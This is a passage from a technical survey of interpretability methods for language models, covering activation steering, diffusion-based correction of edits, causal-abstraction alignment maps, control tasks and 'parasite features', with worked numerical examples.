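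The Fréchet distance compares only the averages and covariances of two sets. A solid, bell-shaped cloud with the same average and covariance as the circle of months would have a distance of zero from it, so these scores don't show that a GLP has learned any curved structure. Luo and colleagues also plotted the top two PCA components of real and generated activations, which looked nearly the same after 20 denoising steps, but that plot omits all other dimensions.

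### Adding noise to an edit and removing it again

To correct an edit, Luo and colleagues borrowed a technique that makes crudely edited images look realistic. They add the steering vector, rescale the result, and mix it with noise up to a chosen level:

$$z = (1-t)\,z_{\text{edit}} + t\,\varepsilon$$

Then the GLP removes the noise in 20 steps, and they undo the rescaling. The noise blurs the unnatural details of the edit, and the GLP fills in natural ones.

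The noise level has to be high enough to blur these details but low enough to keep the edit. A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose natural activations form a bell-shaped cloud with standard deviation $\sigma$ along some direction, and the denoiser is perfect. The average share of an edit along that direction that survives is then

$$\frac{(1-t)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2\sigma^2 + t^2}}$$

| Natural variation $\sigma$ | $t = 0.2$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.8$ |
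|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The off-manifold part of an edit lies in directions where natural activations hardly vary, as in the bottom row. With $t = 0.2$, the correction leaves more than a third of that part. With $t = 0.8$, it removes almost all of it, but also removes three quarters of an edit along a direction of ordinary variation. A rare concept may also vary little across web text, and the correction would then delete it along with the artefacts.

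In this simplified case, the correction is a gradual version of PCA projection, which keeps some directions and deletes the rest. When the natural activations are curved, a diffusion model can correct more than PCA projection can. For example, the midpoint between January and May lies inside the circle of months. Projecting it onto the circle's plane would leave it there, whereas a good denoiser with a little noise would push it outwards to the circle, near March.

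Luo and colleagues used $t = 0.5$ in all their steering experiments. They say more noise allows a stronger correction and less noise preserves more of the original, but they don't report how steering changes with the noise level. The best setting probably depends on the concept, since the table shows that the same level can preserve one edit and delete another.

### Steering with and without the correction

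Steering usually involves a compromise, because a stronger push expresses the concept more clearly but makes the text less fluent. Luo and colleagues therefore varied the strength and plotted the best combinations of concept strength and fluency, with and without the correction. They ran three kinds of test:

- **Sparse autoencoder features.** They steered the larger Llama along 500 random directions from a sparse autoencoder. A language model judged from 0 to 2 how well the text matched each direction's description and how fluent it was.
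- **Personas.** They steered the instruction-tuned version towards evil, sycophantic or hallucinating behaviour, using a GLP trained on the base model. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100.
- **Sentiment.** They made the continuations of 1,000 neutral openings more positive or more negative. A sentiment classifier measured the concept, and the language model's own loss on the text measured fluency.

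In all three, the correction made concepts stronger at the same fluency. Given one opening about childhood, the model repeated the same sentence about being a good student three times without the correction, but wrote about a childhood fascination with a story when the correction was applied.

Luo and colleagues also used larger steering strengths in the corrected examples. At matched fluency, the strength was 1.2 without the correction and 1.6 with it for sentiment, and 2.0 and 3.0 for the evil persona. The larger strengths alone do not show an improvement, because the correction also shrinks the push. If it shrinks the push by 29%, as in the middle of the table above, the effective strengths are 1.1 instead of 1.6 and 2.1 instead of 3.0. The evidence for an improvement is the higher concept score at equal fluency.

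The improvement may not need a diffusion model. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length to an activation makes it 1.4 times as long, which reduces the relative weight of every later layer's update. Some of the gain could therefore come from restoring a normal length. Luo and colleagues compare their method only with uncorrected steering, so their experiments don't separate this effect from the benefit of learning the shape of the activation distribution, or show whether PCA projection would do as well.

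They did find that GLPs with lower training loss correct edits better. When they steered sentiment on the small Llama with GLPs of different sizes and at different points in training, the average of the concept and fluency scores rose as the loss fell. This is good evidence that the correction depends on what the GLP learns about activations, because restoring only the length would need very little training.

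### What does the correction add of its own?

A GLP trained without task labels cannot have memorized a test's answers, but it can replace something the network computed with something plausible. For example, the midpoint between January and July encodes no month. The correction would move it near the circle, and the random noise would determine which month it encodes. The network might then name that month confidently, and a researcher who saw only the answer could think that the edit had caused it.

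One test gives partial evidence of how often this happens. Luo and colleagues took unedited activations from ordinary text, added noise with $t = 0.5$, removed it with the GLP, and put the results back at every token. The larger Llama's loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 when they rebuilt the activations with a sparse autoencoder. On the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 0.086 and 0.222. The correction therefore preserves most of what the language model needs to predict the next word. But these activations were natural, so the GLP had the least to fill in. The loss is also an average over tokens, so it could stay low even if the correction regularly changed a name or a date.

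The correction can also make the model lose the prompt's content, as one example from the steering tests shows. The feature was "specific proper nouns and significant dates", and the prompt asked for the solution of a cubic equation. The model wrote a list of answer options without the correction, but with it invented the history of a "supercomputer equation" supposedly published in 1983. The invented history fits the feature much better but doesn't address the question. The judge scored the concept and fluency, but not whether the text answered the prompt, which was a third criterion in the test of HyperSteer. A correction that replaced the prompt's content with generic, fluent content could therefore score well.

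The GLP also seems to organize activations by concept. Luo and colleagues looked for the single unit that best predicted each of 113 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether an athlete plays baseball. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best units averaged 0.87 in the GLP, and the best neurons averaged 0.82 in the larger Llama. If an edit moves an activation partway towards a concept, such a model may complete the move and add whatever usually accompanies that concept in web text.

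This is useful for steering, but a problem for testing how the network represents something. Suppose an interchange intervention changes a city's country from Japan to France and leaves its language alone. A GLP that has learned that French usually goes with France might change the language too, even if the network stores the two separately. Running the RAVEL benchmark with and without the correction would measure this, because its Iso score counts unintended changes to other attributes. Correcting a random steering vector of the same length would be another useful control, since it would show how much coherent new content the GLP produces when the edit has no meaning.

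Luo and colleagues propose giving the GLP the clean activation as an extra input, so that it has less to infer. They also note that the GLP processes each token separately. Activations that are natural individually may still be inconsistent with each other. For example, the correction could leave one token of a name referring to one person and the next token to another.

### Penalizing unnatural edits during training

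An intervention can be trained to produce natural activations, so that its edits don't need repairing afterwards. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, first asked how often ordinary interventions leave the natural range. Swapping coordinates between natural activations can do this. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre. They prove that the only convex shape that rules this out for every possible swap is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

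They also measured the effect in language models, using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into another. For steering with average differences, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and Boundless DAS, edited activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

This is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. But an unnatural activation can also produce the expected answer in a way that the network never uses on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that takes four numbers and has three units:

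- Unit 1 is $\max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$.
- Unit 2 is $\max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$.
- Unit 3 is $\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$.

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. Subtracting the average of B from the average of A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
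|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both B activations into A, with scores that natural A activations also get. But steering the first B activation works only because of unit 3, which is inactive on all natural inputs. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the vector captures how the network recognizes A. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit to show that the same hidden unit can have no visible effect in one context and switch the answer to a third class in another.

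To discourage such edits, they add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, the algorithm says which values its variables should have afterwards. The researcher finds natural inputs with exactly those values and averages their activations to get a target, $h_{CL}$. The penalty is low when the edited activation $\hat h$ is close to the target and points in the same direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \frac{1}{2}\,\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat h \cdot h_{CL}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{CL}\|}$$

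They tested the penalty on Alpaca and the price-range task from the original Boundless DAS experiments. When its weight was small, edited activations moved closer to natural ones and IIA did not fall.

In a second experiment, on a small network with ten classes, they applied the penalty only within the subspaces of the variables and dropped the usual training loss. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA on new classes was 0.999, compared with 0.997 for ordinary DAS. This version also did better when they trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Because training never used the network's outputs, the high IIA is a real test result, as it was for the Othello probes.

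Relying on averages is a weakness. In the circuit above, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are inactive there, so the circuit classifies it as B. A penalty that pulls edits towards this average could make an intervention fail even if it correctly found how the network represents A. Averages are safer when the activations with the same values form a single compact cluster.

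The penalty's targets depend on the algorithm that the researcher is testing, so they give a flexible map some information about the hypothesis, which could help it supply the behaviour. On an untrained network the penalty should still make false alignments harder, since the natural activations there don't lead to the right answers and the map would have to move away from them. The penalty gives little protection when the network solves the task with a different algorithm. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment with And-Or-And and And-Or, any combination of values that And-Or predicts occurs on some ordinary input, and the network's activation for that input gives the right answer. A sufficiently flexible map could send the edit close to that activation, which would satisfy both the penalty and the test even though the network doesn't use And-Or. Grant and colleagues used only linear maps,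 so their experiments don't test this. They also warn that a small distance doesn't guarantee that no hidden unit is active.

### Carrying one set of activations onto another

The earth mover's distance comes from optimal transport theory, which also gives a map for moving one set of points onto another with the least total movement. Some steering methods collect activations for unwanted and wanted behaviour, then learn such a map to make the first set resemble the second.

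Suppose one coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 for unwanted behaviour and 10, 12 or 14 for wanted behaviour. A steering vector adds the difference between the averages, 11, and gives 11, 12 and 13, which are half as spread out as the wanted values. The optimal transport map, here $2a + 10$, matches the values in order. It sends 0 to 10, 1 to 12 and 2 to 14, so all three results occur naturally. With many coordinates, matching each one separately can still give unnatural combinations.

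A 2024 paper that Jin and colleagues cite applied the idea to both language models and image generators. Its successor, LinEAS, learns steering maps end to end with a loss that compares distributions. Its experiments cover toxic text and the control of generated images. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), includes LinEAS among its methods. However, the toxicity experiment of Simai and colleagues showed that a map that matches more than the averages doesn't always steer better.

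Flow matching, the training method behind the GLP, can learn a more flexible map. Instead of mixing an activation with noise, one mixes an activation $x_0$ from the first set with an activation $x_1$ from the second, and trains a network to predict the direction from one to the other:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad \text{target: } x_1 - x_0$$

Following the predictions from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ then moves an activation from the first set to the second. *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* uses this approach in FlowSteer to move activations from verbose to concise reasoning, and the change depends on the input.

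A map that depends on the input helps when different inputs need different changes. Suppose verbose activations are at (0, 0) for algebra and (0, 10) for geometry, and concise ones are at (3, 0) and (−3, 10). The difference between the verbose and concise averages is (0, 0), so using it as a fixed steering vector does nothing. An input-dependent map can move the algebra activation by (3, 0) and the geometry activation by (−3, 0).

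But matching the two sets doesn't determine which verbose activation maps to which concise one. A map that sent verbose algebra to concise geometry, and verbose geometry to concise algebra, would produce exactly the right set of activations but the wrong subject for every problem. If the training pairs are random, half of the algebra examples have a geometry target. Pairing nearby activations avoids the mistake here, but only because the subjects are further apart than the two styles.

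Such a map can produce entirely natural activations, so successful steering is only weak evidence of how the network represents the behaviour. The map could replace the original activation with one typical of the wanted behaviour, which would give the wanted output however the network represents it. For concise reasoning, shorter responses could come from this replacement or from a change that preserves information about the problem. Accuracy on the original problems is a better check, because a model that has lost information about the question will usually answer it incorrectly.

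## How can one tell a discovered code from a learned behavior?

An intervention can produce the right output either because the network already encodes the variable or because the method learned to produce that output during its own training. To measure how much success the method produces on its own, researchers run it as a control where there is no real code to find. They use several kinds of control, and each rules out some false successes but misses others.

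### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe with enough capacity could memorize a tag for every word in its training data, in which case its accuracy would be poor evidence about ELMo.

A control task keeps the activations and changes the labels. Each distinct word gets one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always be labeled a preposition. To predict these labels, a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

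Suppose there are four words and two tags:

| Word | Activation | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) | noun | noun |
| dog | (1, −1) | noun | verb |
| sing | (−1, 1) | verb | verb |
| eat | (−1, −1) | verb | noun |

A linear probe can read the real tags from the first coordinate with 100% accuracy. The control tags form the XOR pattern, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four right, or 75%. A two-layer probe gets 100% on both. Selectivity, the real accuracy minus the control accuracy, is therefore 25 points for the linear probe and zero for the two-layer probe.

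The results on ELMo's first layer look similar. These are accuracies in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags, but it also learns nearly all the random tags, so its gain may come from its capacity alone. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the usual way to limit a probe's capacity, but it did not help here. A much smaller hidden layer helped, as did stronger penalties on large weights and, for parts of speech, fewer training examples, though each worked only within a narrow range of settings.

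Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which also makes memorizing easier.

Low selectivity can therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite, so it questions the assumption that random tags cannot be present in the activations. Each random tag depends only on the word, so an activation that identifies the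 word also determines the tag.

A control also has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes must therefore detect something besides position.

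Control tasks also work for interventions. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied them to causal abstraction in CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, as Sutter and colleagues note in their paper on the non-linear representation dilemma. Suppose a rotation trained to swap a city's country reaches an IIA of 0.90. For the control, the researcher assigns each city a random country, so that Paris might belong to Peru, and trains a new rotation to produce the assigned country after a swap. If this rotation reaches 0.30, the selectivity is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. If a RevNet reaches 0.98 on the real countries and 0.95 on the random ones, its selectivity is only 0.03, so its higher IIA is weaker evidence of a discovered code.

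High selectivity doesn't prove that the network uses the variable. A limited map fails on random labels because they follow no pattern, but it might still succeed with a wrong rule that follows a pattern the network encodes for some other purpose.

### Untrained networks and random directions

If a method succeeds on a network with random weights, its success can't come from anything the network learned. RevNets failed this control, reaching a perfect IIA on untrained Pythia models. In the task with six objects, nonlinear maps also often exceeded 0.8 on untrained networks.

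A method's failure on an untrained network is less reassuring, because a trained network contains more information that the method can misuse. For example, the two-layer Othello probe computed a disc's colour from its owner and whose turn it was.

A trained network that can't do the task is a closer comparison, since it has learned many features of language but doesn't use the variable as the algorithm requires. The two smaller Pythia models served as this comparison. Results can also depend on when training stops. On hierarchical equality, the algorithm that stores the first object partly aligned with the third layer during the first half of training, and the alignment then faded.

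Random directions instead test whether an edit of the same size anywhere in the space would work as well. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. A random subspace of 128 dimensions contains on average 128/4096, or 3%, of the squared difference between two activations. Swapping such a subspace usually changes very little, so its score mainly reflects how many test cases require no change, as with the random subspaces tested on RAVEL.

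The comparison still favors the trained method, because gradient descent searches a huge number of directions for one that works, whereas the control uses only a few unselected directions. A control task corrects for this by applying the same search to a rule that isn't in the network. The comparison must also account for the size of the edit, as the equal-distance comparison of norm and direction showed.

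### Accuracy plotted against complexity

A researcher can train maps of increasing complexity, rather than choosing one, and compare their interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) curves. In the Pythia experiments, the map depth needed for perfect IIA fell as the models trained.

Plotting IIA against the complexity of the map can separate two algorithms that a powerful map cannot, but it may not rank them consistently. Sutter and colleagues trained a network on the task with six objects, without steering it towards either And-Or-And or And-Or. With a rotation, And-Or had the higher IIA, especially in later layers, where And-Or-And approached chance. With a one-layer RevNet, And-Or-And came close to perfect even when the RevNet's hidden layer had only four units, while And-Or never reached a perfect score in the second layer at any hidden size. A ten-layer RevNet scored almost perfectly on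 both.

The order of the two algorithms therefore depends on the point chosen on the curve. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may have implemented And-Or-And in a simple form early in training and later moved to a nonlinear code, because the rotation's IIA for And-Or-And rose in the last two layers and then fell, while the RevNets' IIA stayed high. The same pattern would appear if And-Or-And were just easier for a small RevNet to compute from the activations.

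To tell these explanations apart, one could draw the same curve for a control, such as an untrained network or random labels. If small maps succeed on the trained network and fail on the control, the trained network accounts for some of their success. The researcher still has to decide how large a gap is enough. The size of the swapped block also matters, as well as the depth of the map, since larger blocks generally raised the IIA.

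### New sentences or new names?

Most papers test an alignment map on data held out from training, but they differ in what they hold out. In their main experiments on indirect objects, Sutter and colleagues made sure that no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets, but the names overlapped. The RevNets' high scores on untrained models come from this split.

They then repeated the test on the 410M model with no names shared between the two sets. The RevNet no longer found an alignment on the untrained network, but its alignment on the fully trained network was still perfect, and the rotation's IIA there was reasonably high. In their discussion, Sutter and colleagues describe the result simply as a failure to generalize, but the failure occurred only on the untrained network.

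Memorization explains this well. In an untrained network, each name has its own arbitrary activation, and the map can learn which combinations of names mean that the person named first is the giver. With 100 names, there are 9,900 ordered pairs, so a million training swaps would include each pair about 100 times. The map has not been trained on the activations of new names. In the trained network, later layers can already distinguish the two sentence patterns for any name, so the map has less to memorize.

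Testing on new names is therefore much stricter than testing on new sentences, and it revealed a false success that tests on ordinary held-out data had missed. But it doesn't reveal when a map has itself learned a general rule. In the task with six objects, every input was a new list of random numbers, so the networks and maps had no names to memorize. The RevNets still matched algorithms that the networks had not been trained to use.

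### How MIB separates training from test

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built some of these precautions into a public benchmark for interpretability methods. Each task has four sets of examples:

- a training set, for finding the variable;
- a validation set, for adjusting settings;
- a public test set, for trying out new methods;
- a private test set, which the organizers keep hidden.

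Researchers submit a variable's location and the function that extracts it, and the organizers score the submission on the private set. For indirect objects, that set contains names and objects that appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set, so the benchmark includes a version of the new-names test.

MIB also uses input pairs chosen in advance so that rival variables predict different answers. Suppose a multiple-choice question has options lettered A to D, and the right answer is D, in fourth place. In the source question, the options are lettered Q to T, and the right answer is Q, in first place. If the swap transfers the answer's position, the output should be A. If it transfers the answer's letter, the output should be Q. A method that copies everything gives Q, so it fails the test for position.

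The methods in MIB differ in how much they learn from the expected outputs. DAS uses these outputs to construct its directions. Principal components and sparse autoencoders construct their directions without the outputs, but a mask trained on the outputs then selects the useful directions. Copying the whole activation involves no training. Mueller and colleagues also keep only examples that the model answers correctly.

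No method did well on the carried digit in two-digit addition. With Llama 3.1 8B, DAS reached 65% at its best layer, while a mask over ordinary neurons reached 58%. With Gemma 2 2B, DAS reached 35% at its best layer, while the neuron mask reached 43%.

A hidden test set stops researchers from tuning their methods to the answers. It doesn't show whether a method that works on new inputs has found the network's own variable, because the map itself can produce the behaviour on new inputs as well as old ones. Scores on the carried digit are low, so if a more flexible linear map scored above 95%, that result would look like a discovery even if the map were producing the behaviour.

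### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda argued in 2024 that swapping a subspace can create an "interpretability illusion" when the subspace combines two perpendicular directions. One direction separates the inputs by the variable but has no effect on the output. The other affects the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary on natural inputs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this argument and the reply to it.

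Suppose an activation has the coordinates $(d, s)$. The first coordinate, $d$, is −1 or 1 depending on the input, and later layers ignore it. The output depends on $s$, which is 0 on every natural input. The method takes the component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the source activation (1, 0) and swaps it into the base activation (−1, 0). The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the edited activation is (0, 1). The output changes because $s$ is now 1, although the network never uses $s$ to represent the variable.

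Copying the whole source activation would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. In this example, copying part of the difference has a larger effect than copying all of it, as Tanyel and Ayvaz often found for directions learned by DAS.

Makelov and colleagues considered such an intervention unfaithful because it relies on a direction in the network's null space, which later layers ignore. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in the same year that this isn't wrong in itself, since the direction in which earlier layers store a variable may have a component that later layers ignore. Geiger is an author of both papers.

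Suppose we change the example so that earlier layers write the variable along the diagonal. Natural activations are then (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and later layers still read only the second coordinate. The diagonal swap again uses the first coordinate, which later layers ignore, but it now turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), the activation the network would produce on the source input. Both swaps use the same direction, so telling which one is an illusion requires looking at the natural activations.

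The dispute therefore narrows the criticism but does not remove it. Checking whether an intervention uses the null space is a poor test for an illusion. A better test is whether the part of the activation that drives the output also varies with the variable on natural inputs.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a wider class of false successes that doesn't need dormant directions or a null space. A parasite feature joins two directions that the network really has but uses separately:

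- A **discriminative direction** separates the inputs by some property. Activations with the property all lie above a threshold $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ along it, and activations without the property all lie below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$.
- A **steering direction** changes the output in a predictable way. The network gives one kind of output when the activation is above a threshold $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ along it, and the other kind below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$.

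Their example is a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. The rule predicts "is" after "the man next to the counter" and "are" after "the woman next to the counter". A language model represents gender, which it needs for pronouns, and has a direction that controls the verb's number, but it shouldn't connect the two in this way.

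Write an activation as $(g, n)$, with gender $g = -1$ for masculine and 1 for feminine, and $n$ for the verb's number. The model prefers "is" when $n$ is below −0.5 and "are" when it is above 0.5. Both subjects are singular, so "the man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). Now take the linear alignment map

$$\varphi(g, n) = (g,\ n - g)$$

which is easy to invert by adding the first coordinate back to the second. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source:

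1. The map sends the base to (−1, 0) and the source to (1, −2).
2. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 0).
3. The inverse sends this to (1, 1), where the model prefers "are".

The swap appears to show that gender determines the verb's number. In fact the map reads the gender of the source and uses it to move the activation along the number direction. This is clearer in the general formula for swapping one coordinate under a linear map:

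$$h' = h_b + \big[r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big]\, w$$

Here $r$ is the direction the map reads and $w$ is the direction it writes. In the example, $r$ is (1, 0), which is gender alone, and $w$ is (1, 1), which is gender and number together.

### Why linear maps have the same problem

Many researchers restrict themselves to linear maps because nonlinear ones can fit almost anything. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable invertible linear map exists whenever a discriminative and a steering direction exist, the two are not parallel, and the following condition holds:

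$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}$$

The quantity $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance from any natural activation to a steering threshold, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the largest natural value along the steering direction, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the widest variation within one class along the discriminative direction.

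If the size of $g$ varies between 0.9 and 1.1 in the gender example, the left side is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the right side is 1.5/1.8 = 0.83, so the condition holds. These two values are also the limits on how much grammatical number the map may write for each unit of gender. The map above writes 1 unit, which is within them. Below 0.83, a swap between genders may fail to reach the other verb, and above 2.5, a swap between two subjects of the same gender may change the verb by accident.

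The theorem also assumes that the network's ordinary outputs match the algorithm's. Swapping an input with itself leaves the activation unchanged under any map, so the network still follows "the woman" with "is", although the rule predicts "are". In the gender experiment, the researchers therefore required only that swaps between subjects of the same gender leave the verb's probabilities unchanged.

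A rotation is more restricted, because it reads and writes along the same direction. If the direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the gender axis, swapping "the man" for "the woman" changes $n$ by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta$, which is at most 1, at $\theta = 45^\circ$. That moves $n$ from −1 to 0, which is not enough to produce "are". But if gender took the values −3 and 3, the same swap at $45^\circ$ would change $n$ by 3 and produce a plural verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for rotations, which mainly requires that $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ exceed $\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$. A rotation cannot amplify the signal it reads, so it works only if the network already represents the property strongly.

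### Gender, addition and sentiment

To test this on real models, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The method rotates the activation, applies an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to the first two coordinates, and swaps one of those coordinates. The form of matrix they used adds three free parameters, an angle and two stretch factors.

For the gender rule, they trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others. Their measure, taken from CausalGym, is the average logarithm of how much more probable the intended kind of verb becomes relative to the original kind. A score of 2.5 means roughly a 12-fold change. These are the scores at the best layer:

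| Model | Rotation | Rotation with the 2 × 2 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, the more flexible map again had a strong effect in many layers, and the rotation had a weaker but noticeable effect. For comparison, the flexible map scored 4.3 in that model on real subject-verb number agreement. In GPT-2 Medium, an ordinary rotation did as well as the flexible map. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open whether rotations find parasites there, but since the rule is false by design, it is hard to see what else the rotation found.

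The gender rule is harmless because nobody would propose it, and a check of the model's ordinary answers would rule it out. The carried digit is different because Llama 3.1 8B answers more than 99% of two-digit sums correctly, and carrying is a sensible hypothesis about how it does so. In 27 + 64 = 91 the ones digits produce a carry, and in 18 + 11 = 29 they don't. Swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81.

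Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a flexible map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others. At layer 20, the map produced the predicted answer at least 96.6% of the time, far above the best DAS score in MIB. They then used the same carry signal to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and each change also worked at least 96.6% of the time. No addition algorithm uses a carry from the ones digits to change the sum by 7, so the success with 10 is no evidence that the model carries in this way.

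A third experiment used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", followed by a question about their sentiment. The researchers trained the map to decide between "positive" and "negative" by whether the subject was entertainment or food, instead of by the adjectives. On new sentences, it made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other. None of the nouns and adjectives in these sentences had appeared in training, so a parasite can also pass a version of the new-names test.

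### Which checks expose a parasite?

The most direct check is to repeat the experiment with an output that the variable can't plausibly control, as in the test with changes of 1 to 9. This control task pairs a real distinction with a false consequence. Random labels would be a weaker test here because there may be no direction that separates them. The map could fail on random labels and still be able to use a real distinction to produce an output that the variable doesn't normally control.

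Another check is to map the intervention's effect over the whole plane the method found. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved test prompts to points spread evenly over this plane and recorded how the output changed at each point. For the gender rule and the carried digit, the two groups of prompts lay apart along one diagonal, and the output changed along the other. For real subject–verb agreement, each group lay in the region that produced its own kind of verb.

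The gender example shows why. In the map's coordinates, "the man" is (−1, 0) and "the woman" is (1, −2). The verb depends on the sum of the coordinates, which is −1 for both. Swapping one coordinate changes the sum, but swapping both does not. A researcher could therefore swap the whole plane as a test that takes less work. If the effect disappears, the method has probably joined two separate directions. The test can also reject a genuine variable if the source activation carries another signal that cancels the variable's effect.

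They also removed the plane from the activation and let Llama continue. Its accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The drop is small but about two and a half times the variation reported for the random planes (0.13 points), so the plane may play a minor role. Networks can also compensate for missing parts, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out. A positive control would help, in which the researcher removes directions known to matter and checks that accuracy falls. Removal would not work as a test for the gender rule, because the model doesn't follow that rule.

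Keeping activations natural gives limited protection. The edited activation in the example, (1, 1), is what the feminine plural "the women" would produce, so a model of natural activations would not correct it. The penalty of Grant and colleagues would work better because it compares the edit with the average activation for inputs that have the intended value. All the feminine subjects in the experiment are singular, so this average is (1, −1), which is 2 units from the parasitic edit.

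The weakest point in the argument is the idea of unrelated directions, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues define informally. One sign is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as gender and verb number. Another is that moving along one doesn't change how the network responds to the other. Carrying and the tens digit are plainly related, so the case against the carried digit depends on the tests with other numbers, the maps of the plane and the removal experiment. The researchers also note that even when they find a parasite, the network could still encode the variable nonlinearly.

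### Controls for each family of methods

The table compares the methods by how they were trained and tested. A method trained without the target outputs can't memorize them, although it can still fail in other ways.

| Method | Trained on | Sees target outputs? | Controls its authors ran | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS and Boundless DAS | Outputs an algorithm predicts | Yes | Untrained networks, rival algorithms, new prompts | A real distinction paired with a false output |
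| Rotation with a 2 × 2 matrix | Outputs an algorithm predicts | Yes | False outputs, maps of the plane, removal of the plane | Untrained networks, random labels |
| RevNet | Outputs an algorithm predicts | Yes | Untrained networks, known algorithms, several depths, new names | A network known to use a nonlinear code |
| HyperDAS | Expected answers after a swap | Yes | Hidden question words, no access to the prompts | Untrained target model, random subspace |
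| Othello probe edits | Board labels | Only to choose the starting layer | Untrained network, impossible boards | Simpler labels, which later work supplied |
| K-Steering | Style labels | Only to tune the strength | Separate classifier, language model judge | Random style labels |
| Kernelized erasure | Concept labels | No | Other types of classifier | Running the later layers after erasure |
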